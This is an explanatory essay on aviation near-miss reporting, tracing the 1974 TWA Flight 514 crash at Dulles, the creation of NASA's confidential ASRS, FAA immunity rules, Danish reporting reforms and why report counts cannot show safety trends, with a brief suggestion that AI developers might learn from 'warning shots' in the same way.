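# Learning from aviation near misses, and what it implies for AI warning shots

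## Near misses and the crash that led the United States to collect them

Investigators can learn what makes flying dangerous from crashes and from the far larger number of flights on which something went wrong but everyone landed safely. Since the 1970s, the United States has collected accounts of such flights from the pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics involved, chiefly through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs ASRS, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and operates air traffic control, pays for it.

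In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, explained why flights that ended safely are worth studying. He pointed out that crashes are rare, so investigators have few to compare. The pilots are often dead, and those who survive may face ruinous lawsuits if they admit a mistake. Investigators therefore tend to establish what happened better than why. Less serious incidents are frequent, the crews survive them, and most crews will talk if someone protects them.

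This section starts by defining four terms, each with an example from late 1974 on the approach to runway 12 at Dulles International Airport, outside Washington. In every example, the danger was a descent below a safe height.

- An accident is an event that kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages the aircraft. On 1 December a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet descended too early and hit a mountain.
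- An incident is any other event that affected safety or could have done so. Half an hour before the crash, a controller cleared another airline's flight for the same approach while it was still far out. The pilot was unsure how low he could go, asked, and got a safe altitude.
- A near miss is an incident that could have become an accident and did not, through luck or a late correction. In October a United Airlines crew had gone down to the altitude the TWA crew would later choose, also too early, and landed unharmed.
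- A precursor is a condition or event that lies on the causal path to a kind of accident. Here it was the controllers' practice of clearing aircraft for an approach without stating a minimum altitude.

Every near miss is an incident, but many incidents never come close to killing anyone. A precursor can persist for years before it contributes to an accident.

### TWA Flight 514

Flight 514, a Boeing 727 with 85 passengers and 7 crew, was bound for Washington National Airport but diverted to Dulles because of crosswinds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents but cannot regulate, published the fullest account in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). According to the report, a controller turned the aircraft onto a line that led straight to runway 12 when it was more than 80 miles out. The published approach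 followed that line only from a point called Round Hill inward, and pilots could descend to 1,800 feet only after passing that point.

At 11:04 the aircraft was level at 7,000 feet, 44 nautical miles from the airport and well short of Round Hill. The Dulles controller cleared it for the approach without giving an altitude. The captain took this as permission to go down to 1,800 feet at once, and the first officer, who was flying, began the descent. On the way down, the captain had doubts when he noticed on the chart that the minimum altitude between Front Royal, a radio beacon to the west, and Round Hill was 3,400 feet. He discussed it with the crew and decided that the minimum did not apply because he was not on that route. The chart's side view, to which the crew apparently gave most of their attention, showed 1,800 feet at a point six miles from the airport and left out Round Hill. The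 altitudes missing from the side view were on the same sheet, in the view from above.

The aircraft sank a little below 1,800 feet in turbulence. At 11:10 it hit the west slope of Mount Weather at roughly 1,670 feet, about 25 nautical miles from Dulles, killing everyone aboard. The controller had just seen an altitude readout of 2,000 feet, and when he called to check it, he got no answer.

A trained crew and a trained controller understood one short phrase differently, and the NTSB traced the confusion to the spread of radar. Controllers had their own list of minimum altitudes, which pilots could not see, and often sent aircraft lower than the published charts allowed. Pilots had come to rely on this. The captain believed that no controller would clear him for an approach until the way down was free of obstacles. The controller thought the crew was navigating for itself and was therefore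 responsible for keeping clear of the ground. Under the FAA's manual, the controller's duty to state an altitude depended on whether Flight 514 was a "radar arrival", a term the manual did not define. After almost a year, the Board's five members still could not agree on whether it was one under the rules. The majority thought the rules had let the controller treat the flight as a nonradar arrival, though he should have handled it as a radar arrival. Two members dissented, saying that it was plainly a radar arrival and that the controller had failed to apply the rule.

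### Where United's warning went

In January 1974 an airline set up an internal scheme that let its pilots report safety problems anonymously, and promised not to punish them. The NTSB did not name the airline, but *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), in ASRS's monthly newsletter CALLBACK, identifies it as United and the scheme as its Flight Safety Awareness Program.

In October a United crew used the scheme to report a flight into Dulles. The controller had cleared them for the approach to runway 12 when they were expecting a different runway. The captain saw 1,800 feet on the side view of the chart, overlooked the higher minimum that applied before Round Hill, and descended to 1,800 feet. The crew worked out only after landing that they had been at that altitude some 25 miles from the airport's beacon. Six weeks later, TWA's aircraft struck ground about 130 feet below that altitude.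 The different outcomes probably depended on each aircraft's exact track and how well it held its height, and neither crew knew that the mountain made these matter.

United investigated the report, and one of its representatives spoke to FAA staff at the Dulles tower. He understood that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles out, which is still on the far side of Mount Weather from the airport, and would watch such flights on radar when other duties allowed. The airline also went over the chart with several of its other pilots, all of whom read it correctly. It concluded that it had no need to change its procedures or recommend anything to the FAA. It then sent a notice to all its crews, warning them that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own and that they should check every minimum altitude before starting down.

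TWA's pilots never saw the notice because airlines had no channel for passing warnings to each other. The FAA also had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report unsafe procedures around airports. Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing said people kept such reports from the FAA and the airlines because they feared punishment.

Later accounts make United's warning sound firmer than the NTSB's does. CALLBACK says the FAA "was notified". Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, went further in an interview for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, *Safety through confidentiality*. She said United had told the FAA that its crews found the wording confusing, and the FAA replied that it did not know what to do with the information. The NTSB is the better source because it took its evidence within months of the events, and it found only a conversation with one tower and a considered decision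 to go no further. On its account, the warning stalled partly inside United, which asked a few pilots, found that they understood the chart, and apparently treated the October flight as one crew's slip when other crews could make the same mistake.

The missing channel is only part of the explanation, since the FAA had heard about the problem from elsewhere. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's procedures in 1967, and TWA itself wrote in July 1970 that approach clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study, sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December, and cancelled the notice the following June. It was still corresponding with the Air Force when Flight 514 crashed, and set out its position ten days later. FAA witnesses nevertheless testified that they had not known of any possible misunderstanding. The NTSB did not accept this and listed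 the agency's failure to act in time as a contributing factor. TWA's management had also known of the ambiguity for four years by then, but United's report could have added the name of a particular approach and proof that a qualified crew had already misread it.

### From the FAA's programme to NASA's

The FAA started a reporting scheme before the NTSB had finished its investigation. Witnesses at the hearing in early 1975 had asked for a system that gave immunity to people who filed reports, and according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), the NTSB also recommended an incident reporting system. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting Program began on 30 April 1975, according to the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, and the NTSB dates the first circular about it to 9 May. The programme invited pilots, controllers and anyone else to report hazards to the FAA, which promised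 a limited waiver of discipline in return.

The evidence shows only that the offer drew few or no reports. Connell recalled in an AOPA interview more than forty years later that the programme had received none after six months. Reynard is less specific, saying that misgivings about the FAA's role soon became obvious. Six months without reports cannot have prompted the FAA to seek another recipient, because it signed its agreement with NASA on 15 August 1975, three and a half months after the launch.

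The misgivings arose because the office that invited pilots to report their own mistakes belonged to the agency that could suspend their licences for those mistakes. The agency had promised not to, but pilots had to take that promise on trust. Connell recalled that the Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information, and argued that NASA should. She also gave much of the credit to James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, who fought what she called a "significant bureaucratic battle" for strong immunity for those who reported.

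NASA had no power to fine or ground pilots. It also had its own reason to want the work, because its Ames Research Center in California already employed a group that studied human error in flying and had begun to design an anonymous reporting scheme on a military model. Under the agreement, the FAA would supply the money and the waiver, and NASA would receive the reports, remove the names and analyse them. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, counted 1,464 reports in the system's first quarter.

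That number may not be due to the change of recipient alone, because other things changed too. Both schemes offered a waiver, but if Connell is right, the immunity was stronger the second time. The FAA's overview of the system, *ASRS*, also stresses that an advisory committee drawn from across the industry helped to develop it from the beginning and promoted it among the unions' members. The change of recipient was probably the largest difference between the schemes, but nobody tested its effect separately.

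CALLBACK's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) names four principles on which NASA's researchers built the system and on which it still runs. Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, defines each of them:

- Voluntary: people report because they choose to. Reynard's argument for this was that compulsion may bring in more reports, but shallower ones, from people who wonder how someone will use them.
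- Confidential: NASA removes the names of people and companies and anything else that could identify them.
- Non-punitive: the FAA will not use a report in disciplinary action against anyone. It also waives the penalty for some inadvertent violations, on conditions. Accidents and crimes fall outside the protection.
- Independent: the organisation that holds the reports does not regulate or discipline the people who send them.

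United's 1974 scheme had already met the first three of these within one company. The FAA's 1975 programme was voluntary, covered the whole country and came with some promise of protection. The arrangement with NASA was also national, but it was independent of the regulator.

### Other sources of safety data

ASRS now works alongside several other sources:

- Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAP) let an airline's employees report to a joint committee of the airline, the union and the FAA.
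- The Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP) is the equivalent for air traffic controllers.
- Mandatory reports are those the law requires, such as an airline's immediate notice to the NTSB of an accident or of certain serious incidents.
- Flight-data monitoring is the routine analysis of data recorded on ordinary flights, which can reveal events that no one reported.
- ASIAS, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, pools airlines' reports and flight data with the FAA's own data.

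A single airline's reporting programme can repeat the failure of October 1974 if its reports stay inside the company. The FAA overview makes this point about ASAP and adds that most airline programmes support sharing their data with ASRS.

### What the Dulles case leaves open

The crash brought about the changes, though people usually cite the history of ASRS as an argument for learning from near misses. By November 1975 the FAA had ordered ground-proximity warning systems for all airliners, revised the rules on what pilots must do after an approach clearance, and changed its procedures so that controllers would state an altitude. AOPA gives ASRS part of the credit for the last change, but the NTSB recorded it five months before ASRS opened, so ASRS can at most have helped to refine it. The history of ASRS's founding therefore doesn't show how much of aviation's later gain in safety came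 from events that killed no one and how much came from crashes such as this one.

The answer matters outside aviation because AI developers might hope to learn in the same way. They would study what is often called a warning shot, an AI failure that does limited harm and shows that a much worse one of the same kind is possible. United's flight in October 1974 did no harm, but it showed what could happen to the next crew that read the chart the same way. Aviation's experience may also help to answer whether AI developers could collect such events, recognise them as warnings and act on them before the worse failure comes.

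## Getting people to report

A pilot who reports her own mistake to ASRS gives one government agency evidence that another, the FAA, could use to suspend her licence. To encourage reporting, the FAA makes two promises. It will not use the report against her, and if it learns of the mistake some other way, it will usually not punish her. The promises rest on different rules and cover different cases, though pilots tend to call both "immunity".

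### What the FAA promises

The first promise is a regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, which bars the FAA from using a report to ASRS, or any information it derives from one, in an enforcement action. The only exceptions are information about accidents and crimes. The FAA cannot use even a report in which a pilot admits breaking a rule on purpose, as long as no accident or crime was involved.

The second promise is the waiver of sanction. Its terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), which pilots know as Advisory Circular 00-46F. The FAA regards filing a report as the sign of a constructive attitude, and it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if the case meets four conditions:

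1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It involved no crime, no accident and nothing that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the five years before the event.
4. The person can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of noticing it or of when he or she should have noticed it.

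The waiver covers only the penalty. The FAA can still investigate and record a finding that the pilot broke a rule, and that finding then counts against her under the third condition. Pilots may file as many reports as they like, and only a finding of violation uses up the waiver. They sometimes loosely describe this as immunity that works once every five years.

The waiver also has a weaker legal basis than the ban on using reports. The FAA states that the circular is guidance without the force of law, so the agency can change the waiver's terms by issuing a new circular.

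### One report, day by day

The following case is invented, and the dates after the first week are only illustrative.

- Day 0: A private pilot flying past a busy airport cuts the corner of airspace that she may not enter without a controller's clearance. The controller sees her on radar and tells her by radio that she may have broken a rule, which pilots call a Brasher warning. She had not meant to enter, and nobody comes to harm.
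- Day 2: She files a report on NASA's website. She explains how she misread her map display, and gives her name and contact details in a part of the form called the identification strip. Her deadline is day 10, because the controller's warning told her about the violation at once.
- Day 7: Two analysts have read the report by now. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives them five working days for this first reading. One of them may telephone her with questions.
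- Day 20: NASA returns the strip with a time stamp and keeps no copy. It can no longer connect her with the report, and the strip is her proof that she filed in time.
- Day 40: An FAA inspector asks her about the flight. The FAA never receives the report, and according to Air Facts Journal, a magazine for pilots, it usually has other information that leads it to investigate. Here it has the radar track and the controller's account. The inspector cannot get the report from NASA, but he can use whatever she tells him directly.
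- Day 120: The FAA finds that she entered the airspace without a clearance. She produces the strip, and her case meets the other three conditions. The FAA records the violation and imposes no penalty.

If she makes the same mistake three years later and reports it just as promptly, the FAA can suspend her licence, because the first finding is less than five years old. She would also have lost the waiver if she had cut the corner on purpose. In both cases the FAA couldn't use her reports as evidence. But if she had hit another aircraft, NASA would have sent her report to the NTSB and the FAA with her name on it.

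### The dispute of 1979

The original waiver was much broader. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law-journal history of the scheme's first years, explains that one report protected everyone involved in an incident, no matter who filed it. FAA inspectors who learned of a violation had 45 days to ask NASA whether it held a report on the event. If NASA had one, or if the inspectors missed the deadline, the FAA took no disciplinary action. The main exceptions were accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

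In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, announced that he would abolish the waiver. NASA would still keep reports confidential, but filing one would make no difference to a case the FAA had built from other evidence.

Bond argued that the waiver protected wrongdoers and made the rules less of a deterrent. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and he said the waiver had prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they had done something that might be close to a violation. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. He also thought the FAA would lose little by ending the waiver. His regional directors told him that ASRS had produced nothing significant that they didn't already know. And observers or third parties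 had filed six in ten of the reports that involved human error, which suggested to him that reports would keep coming without it.

Groups representing pilots, controllers and business aircraft operators all objected. They admitted that some people abused the waiver, but thought this was worth tolerating to get accounts of human error that nobody else was collecting. NASA's managers checked about 3,300 of the FAA's queries and found a matching report for only 175, of which 21 concerned conduct that the waiver did not cover. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had lapsed because the agency failed to query NASA within 45 days.

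Bond's claim that the FAA already knew about the problems was also doubtful. Two pilots had told ASRS that controllers at Las Vegas had assigned them 3,500 feet while directing them over high ground. One had asked for the minimum safe altitude at least three times before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. NASA passed this on to the FAA, which changed its procedures there. The hazard was much like the one at Dulles five years earlier.

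Bond's figures show that the FAA lost some cases because of the waiver, though probably fewer than he claimed. They do not show how many reports the FAA would lose by abolishing the waiver. Burton asked him for an estimate, and the subcommittee found his answers inadequate. The closest precedent was an FAA scheme for reporting near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971. According to testimony before the subcommittee, the FAA revoked immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply and the scheme closed. Pilots also complained that the FAA had manipulated or left out data from a study of near collisions in those years, so the loss of immunity may not have been the only reason reports fell.

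Distrust made matters worse. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association said nobody would describe an incident in detail if the FAA would then build a case on it. Under Bond's plan, the FAA would still never have seen the reports, but Eisenbraun found the same misunderstanding at the hearing in April. Bond had announced the plan in the same speech as a tougher policy on violations, with fines of up to $25,000. An ASRS study had also just contradicted the FAA's projections of near collisions. Anyone who changes the terms of a reporting scheme should expect reporters to act on what they believe the new terms are.

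Under pressure from Congress and the industry, Bond accepted a compromise. The waiver would cover only the person who filed the report, and that person would have to prove they had filed it. The FAA could complete its investigation and record a finding. Anyone the FAA had found in violation since the first programme began in 1975 would not qualify for the waiver, a condition the FAA has since replaced with the five-year limit. In return, the ban on using reports became a regulation.

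NASA kept receiving reports under the narrower waiver, and the monthly total rose from about 400 in the early days of ASRS to 8,841 in 2023. This increase doesn't show that the narrower waiver works as well as the old one. Eisenbraun expected more reports about each incident because every crew member now had to file one to be protected. NASA also now accepts reports that airlines forward from their own programmes, which raises the total regardless of the waiver's terms.

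### Reporting to a committee that includes the regulator

In an ASAP, by contrast, the FAA helps decide what happens to each report. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, a joint committee of the employer, the union and the FAA votes on whether to accept it. If the members agree by consensus to accept the report, the FAA will generally take no action over an apparent violation, and the committee will typically work out how to correct the problem. If they reject it, the FAA may take action against the reporter.

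The committees turn away reports that involve an intentional disregard for safety, a crime, drugs or alcohol, or deliberate falsification. GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by a network of airlines, regulators and unions, includes a similar list that Alaska Airlines drew up for employees not covered by an ASAP. The airline also kept the right to discipline someone for a series of errors that showed a general lack of care, and it defined a series as "anything over one". An employee who had reported one honest mistake would have had reason to hesitate before reporting another.

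A committee inside a company can produce remedies that suit that company, which a national system may not. But reporters have to trust both their employer and their regulator. A NASA overview of ASRS warns that people in such programmes may not be fully candid, even with limited immunity, for fear of liability, and that a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad.

How much the FAA gives up by promising not to act on reports that it helps to review depends on what it would have known without them. A report is "sole-source" if the FAA has no other evidence of the event. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026), which runs an ASAP for operators of charter and business aircraft, counted 760 reports from its members between January and June 2026. Of these, 703 (about 92%) were sole-source. The other 57 mainly concerned declared emergencies, Brasher warnings and pilot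 deviations, which air traffic control usually notices.

The FAA gave up almost nothing by promising not to punish the people who filed the 703 sole-source reports, because it had no other evidence with which to start a case. This is the best answer to Bond's argument about wrongdoers, though it doesn't apply to the other 57 reports, where protection may have cost the FAA a penalty. The 760 reports described only 432 events, so fewer than 703 events were known only through ASAP. "Sole-source" also refers only to what the FAA knew, and an operator might have found some of the events in its own flight data. The figures also don't show how many people would have reported without protection.

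### Whether protection brings in more reports

Denmark offers the best evidence on how to get people to report, because its reporters lost their protection and then gained a stronger form of it within about four years. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) gives the regulator's account of both changes. In 1997 the country's freedom-of-information law forced the regulator to disclose the contents of the reports it held. In 1998 the regulator received half as many reports as in 1996.

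In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on national television what kept people from reporting, and a parliamentary committee asked the association to make its case. Parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, dates the new rules to August of that year. They made it illegal not to report and illegal for the authorities to disclose a report, and they barred prosecuting people on the basis of their own reports. According to GAIN, people had to report within 72 hours to get immunity, which did not cover accidents, deliberate sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse.

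The table gives the main counts. A loss of separation is an event in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow.

| What people reported | Before the change | After the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences, when disclosure began in 1997 | 1996 level | Half that level in 1998 | Christensen |
| Pilots' reports, under the 2001 law | Level under the older, voluntary scheme | More than 75% higher by July 2003 | Denmark |
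| Controllers' reports, under the 2001 law | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year | GAIN |
| Losses of separation, under the 2001 law | 15 in the previous year | 40 to 50 in the first year | GAIN |

The 65-fold rise in reports, from 15 to 980, exaggerates how much more willing controllers became to report the same kind of event. The earlier total and the earlier number of losses of separation are both 15, so controllers had apparently been reporting little else. Reports of losses of separation roughly tripled. Most of the other 900 or so reports were probably of kinds that controllers had not reported before, though they may well have been useful.

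Even the tripling can't be attributed to protection alone, because reporting became compulsory at the same time. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, also held briefings for its controllers, let them file electronically and set up a new department with six investigators, who replied to everyone who reported. Any of these changes could have raised the count. If pilots' reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law took effect, a 75% increase would not quite have returned them to their level before the disclosures. The increase in reporting did last. Denmark received 3,617 reports in 2002, and Christensen put the average up to March 2007 at about 3,700 a year.

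The fall after 1997 is therefore better evidence about protection than the rise after 2001. Reporters lost confidentiality, and there is no sign that their duty to report changed too. But the accident investigators also stopped giving the regulator supplementary information, so confidentiality was not the only thing that changed. Something similar seems to have happened in the Netherlands, where prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 incident at Schiphol in which a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned their take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. The court found the controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon reported in FlightGlobal that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, linked the case to a 50% drop in reporting.

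Dekker and Laursen claim that reports generally rise hugely when a system becomes confidential, and fall sharply or stop when a court case threatens to expose the people who file them. Their evidence for the rise includes the Danish figures, so it is not independent confirmation. Together, the cases make it likely that people report less when they lose protection. It is harder to say how much more they report when they gain it, because the organisations that introduce protection usually make other changes too.

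These counts don't prove that flying became safer. In 2002, Danish private pilots were involved in 23 reported runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway when it should not. The regulator ran a campaign against incursions that autumn. The count rose to 52 in 2003 and then fell each year to 9 in 2006. Christensen saw a gradual improvement, and he may be right, particularly as the total number of reports held steady. But the campaign probably taught people to recognise and report incursions, so the rise in 2003 may not mean that more of them happened. The later fall could partly reflect fading interest in reporting them.

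### Where to draw the line

Every scheme described so far refuses to protect some people. Safety specialists call the principle behind this "just culture". James Reason, the psychologist whose definition GAIN adopted, described it as an atmosphere of trust in which people are encouraged to provide safety information and know the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. He preferred it to the "no-blame" culture of the 1990s, which had no way to deal with people who wilfully, and often repeatedly, took dangerous risks. In his foreword to the guide, he estimated that only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events are judged culpable. If so, organisations can protect most reporters and still punish the few who deserve it.

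The guide offers a "substitution test" for finding the line. An investigator asks a colleague with similar experience and qualifications whether he or she would have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. If the answer is "probably not", blame serves no purpose. The test is harder to apply than it sounds, because a colleague who knows there is a trap can easily say that he or she would have avoided it. The United pilots who read the Dulles chart correctly in 1974 were answering a question about it, while the crew that misread it had been flying an approach.

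Regulators also differ on what conduct they punish. New Zealand's regulator tries to act only against recklessness, which is worse than ordinary negligence. But when the guide appeared, the country's aviation law still made carelessness an offence. The regulator believed this made many people hesitate to report, since they had to rely on its director's discretion. Britain's policy was not to prosecute inadvertent breaches that the regulator learned about only through a report, unless they amounted to gross negligence.

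A 2003 European Union directive required member states to set up mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting much like Denmark's. Regulation 376/2014 replaced it and has applied since November 2015. The regulation defines a just culture as one that does not punish people for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Unlike the FAA's waiver, it also bars employers from penalising staff over a reported event, except for wilful misconduct or a very serious disregard of an obvious risk.

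### How protection fails

A promise of protection reassures reporters only about the organization that made it. The FAA's waiver covers the FAA's own fines and suspensions. It does not stop an employer from punishing a mistake it learns about from another source, and it would not have helped the Dutch controllers, who faced a criminal court. Danish controllers raised the same worry when Naviair briefed them on the new law, and managers explained that the law kept the reports from the media and protected reporters from prosecution. NASA's long record of confidentiality also helps to reassure reporters. In a 1979 circular, the FAA stated that there had been no breach of confidentiality in more than 17,000 reports, and in 2021 it said that there had still been none under NASA's management. NASA had received more than two million reports by the end of 2023.

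Protection can also attract people who report mainly to get it. In its notes on the ASRS database, the FAA acknowledges that people may report to reduce their culpability, but says this is becoming the exception. AOPA calls it a myth that most people file for the immunity, noting that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with infractions. That implies about 58% do, and the figure doesn't show how many of those pilots would have reported without the immunity.

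It may not matter much if a pilot files to protect her licence, since she still has to describe what happened. ASRS's advisory subcommittee evaluated the system in 1979, when the waiver was at its most generous, and judged 97% of the data relevant to safety. The subcommittee was defending the system, so its judgement deserves some caution. The more serious drawback is probably that the waiver gives people a reason to report events in which they may have broken a rule, but no similar reason to report a confusing sign or a badly drawn chart.

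Public-records laws can also stop people from sharing reports with the organisation best placed to fix the problem. At a 2026 US Senate hearing on close calls, covered by the aviation news site AVweb, Senator Shelley Moore Capito asked whether the official data on near misses were complete. Chris Sununu, who heads the main airline association, replied that the data existed but that there were thousands more near misses than the public hears about. Todd Hauptli, who heads the American Association of Airport Executives, said that airports did not get all the information they needed. Many airports are public bodies that must answer requests for their records, so pilots, airlines and controllers sometimes hold back reports that might end up in the press. Yet it is usually the airport that can change a sign or retrain the drivers who cross its taxiways.

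Hauptli gave no figure for how much information airports miss, and airports have their own interest in secrecy, since a published report could help someone sue them. The Danish experience of 1997 still makes his account plausible. His association wants Congress to bar airports from disclosing data from their safety programmes to anyone except certain FAA-certificated operators. But AVweb points out that public airports use public money and assets, and that oversight of them cannot be closed to scrutiny.

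Denmark dealt with the conflict by closing the reports to the public and requiring the regulator to publish statistics from them, without names. ASRS goes further and lets anyone search its reports once NASA has removed the identifying details. Neither solution would work quite as well for a single airport. A useful report has to identify the taxiway and the sign, and at a small airport that may be enough for colleagues to guess who wrote it. An airport could still publish the reported hazards and what it did about each one, while keeping the original accounts confidential. AVweb mentions no duty to do this in the association's proposal, and without one an airport could ignore a warning and hide from the public that it had received it.

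## What happens to a report, and what counts of reports cannot show

In April 2025 an airline crew landed on runway 24R at Los Angeles and left it by taxiway V, which soon reaches a parallel runway, 24L. They had to stop at a painted line short of 24L, and both pilots later thought the aircraft's nose might have crossed it. The controller didn't mention a crossing. Each pilot sent a report to ASRS, whose staff combined the two into one record. NASA's *LAX Taxiway Design Concerns* (2025), a warning to the airport and the FAA that July, includes that record.

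### From the form to the database

NASA describes the route that such a report takes:

1. Intake. Reports arrive through NASA's website, by post or from airlines' ASAPs.
2. Screening. Within five working days, two analysts put it in a broad category and decide how much more work it deserves. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If they see a hazard that someone else should know about, they can issue an alert.
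3. Merging. Staff bring together all the reports on the same event. The two Los Angeles reports became one record with two narratives.
4. Analysis. Some reports go on to a full analysis. An analyst, who may first telephone the reporter, codes the event in a fixed vocabulary so that others can search for it. The codes for the Los Angeles event include a runway incursion that the flight crew detected.
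5. De-identification. Staff return the identification strip and remove whatever could reveal the reporter. The Los Angeles record still names the airport and the taxiway, but it gives only the month and a six-hour block of the day, and describes the aircraft as "Commercial Fixed Wing".
6. Release. After a final check of the coding, the record enters the public database and NASA destroys the original report.

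NASA keeps the broad category of every report but prepares a full record only for those its analysts select. CALLBACK says the public database holds the "most engaging, pertinent reports". Anyone who searches it therefore sees only events that people chose to report and analysts then selected.

Destroying the originals protects reporters, but it also means that nobody can ask them further questions. NASA tells users in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify reports and cannot confirm their details. A record is the account of one person, or sometimes two or three, and some reporters wrote partly to qualify for the waiver.

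The volume of reports makes it hard for ASRS to do much more. In 2023 it received 106,087 reports, an average of 408 per working day, which is about as many as it received in a month at first. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million.

### What an alert can do

By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alert messages, or about one alert for every 280 reports. The ratio was about one in 190 before 2014 and about one in 600 from 2014 to 2023, based on some 928,000 reports and the total of 1,556 alerts in NASA's breakdown by subject. In February 2026, when NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, it was about one in 250.

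NASA also uses the reports that don't lead to alerts in its newsletter, research and database, so a low ratio of alerts to reports doesn't mean that the rest are wasted. Many reports probably describe a pilot's own mistake, which no outside body can fix, and one alert can draw on several reports. A quarter of the alerts from 2014 to 2023 concerned the condition and upkeep of airports, where someone can usually repaint a line or replace a sign. The ratio also doesn't measure how many hazards the analysts overlooked among hundreds of reports a day.

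NASA sends time-critical alerts as Alert Bulletins and the rest as For Your Information notices. It discusses some of both in a monthly teleconference with the FAA and others. NASA has no authority to correct a hazard, so it can only alert someone who has it. It also attaches a disclaimer to its warnings. In the Los Angeles notices, it wrote that it did not have enough detail to judge the accuracy of the report or the gravity of the problem. The recipients must assess both themselves, without being able to question the reporter.

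One of NASA's own examples of success also comes from Los Angeles. In 2023 NASA sent the airport a notice about the markings, signs and charting of a taxiway area. An airport representative replied that the area met the standards, but accepted that the painted X on the pavement might be hard to see in bad weather. The representative said the airport would repaint the X, enlarge it and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for an active taxiway. An inspector would presumably have passed the area, but a report from someone who had used it showed that the standard marking was not enough. NASA's account doesn't confirm that the airport did the work.

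Another notice that year concerned the holding pattern at a radio beacon called Gipper. A holding pattern is the racetrack-shaped path that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA found that the pilots' and controllers' charts disagreed about the pattern's direction, and said it should have the charts corrected by 5 October. The controllers at Dulles in 1974 had also worked from information that differed from the pilots' charts, but this time the FAA learned of the mismatch from a report.

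On 3 June 2025, NASA sent out the crew's account of taxiway V as a For Your Information notice. On 17 July it issued an Alert Bulletin, because a tower controller had described a more serious event, also in April. The controller had cleared an airliner to take off on 24L, then cancelled the clearance after noticing that another aircraft had passed the stop line on taxiway W and was close to the runway or on it. The controller's manager said there had been more than ten such events, perhaps twelve, in the year since taxiways V and W were built.

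So the tower had known about the problem before NASA wrote to it. The bulletin also went to the airport's management, the FAA's other offices and the pilots' unions, and may still have helped by telling them that a controller considered the taxiways dangerous. NASA reserves this grade of alert for urgent matters, but the bulletin came at least eleven weeks after the event. NASA doesn't give the date the controller's report arrived, so some of the delay may have been in filing it.

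That October NASA sent the airport another notice, *LAX Taxiway Signage, Markings and Lighting* (2025). A captain had turned off runway 24R at night onto taxiway Y, which was closed. The taxiway's sign was still up and a painted line still led onto it, with no marking to warn pilots off. An airport employee told the captain the next day that many pilots had trouble there and that it was a known issue. The 2023 notice was probably about a different stretch of pavement, because the crew in April had still found taxiway Y on their chart. If so, the airport had been warned about one confusing stretch and then closed another without marking it properly. An alert can prompt an airport to repaint a particular X, but it can't make the airport look for the same fault elsewhere.

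### Why more reports need not mean more danger

The number of reports ASRS receives depends partly on how much airlines fly, so it can't by itself show whether flying has become safer or more dangerous. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when airlines flew much less because of the pandemic. Between 2014 and 2023, they rose by 18%, from 90,100 to 106,087.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, rejected this use of the counts in a review of NASA's work. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), nobody can calculate reliable rates or trends from ASRS because reporting is voluntary. There are three separate difficulties:

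- Reporters select themselves. Pilots filed 69% of the reports in February 2026, while controllers and mechanics filed about 3% each. The difference says little about how many hazards each group sees.
- The number of flights is missing. Ten reports about an airport with a hundred landings a day mean something different from ten about an airport with a thousand.
- People's reasons for reporting change. After an airliner crashed in Kentucky in 2006 while trying to take off from the wrong runway, ASRS saw a spike in reports of wrong-runway use. Pilots had presumably been making the mistake all along, and the crash made it seem worth reporting.

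A made-up example shows how far the count can mislead. Suppose people report 100 events of some kind in one year and 200 the next, and that the share of events they report rises from 10% to 25%. The number of events is the number of reports divided by the share reported:

- First year: 100 ÷ 0.10 = 1,000 events
- Second year: 200 ÷ 0.25 = 800 events

Reports have doubled and events have fallen by a fifth, from 1,000 to 800. If the number of flights has also fallen, from 1,000,000 to 700,000, then the rate has risen from 1 event per thousand flights to about 1.14, and each flight has become riskier.

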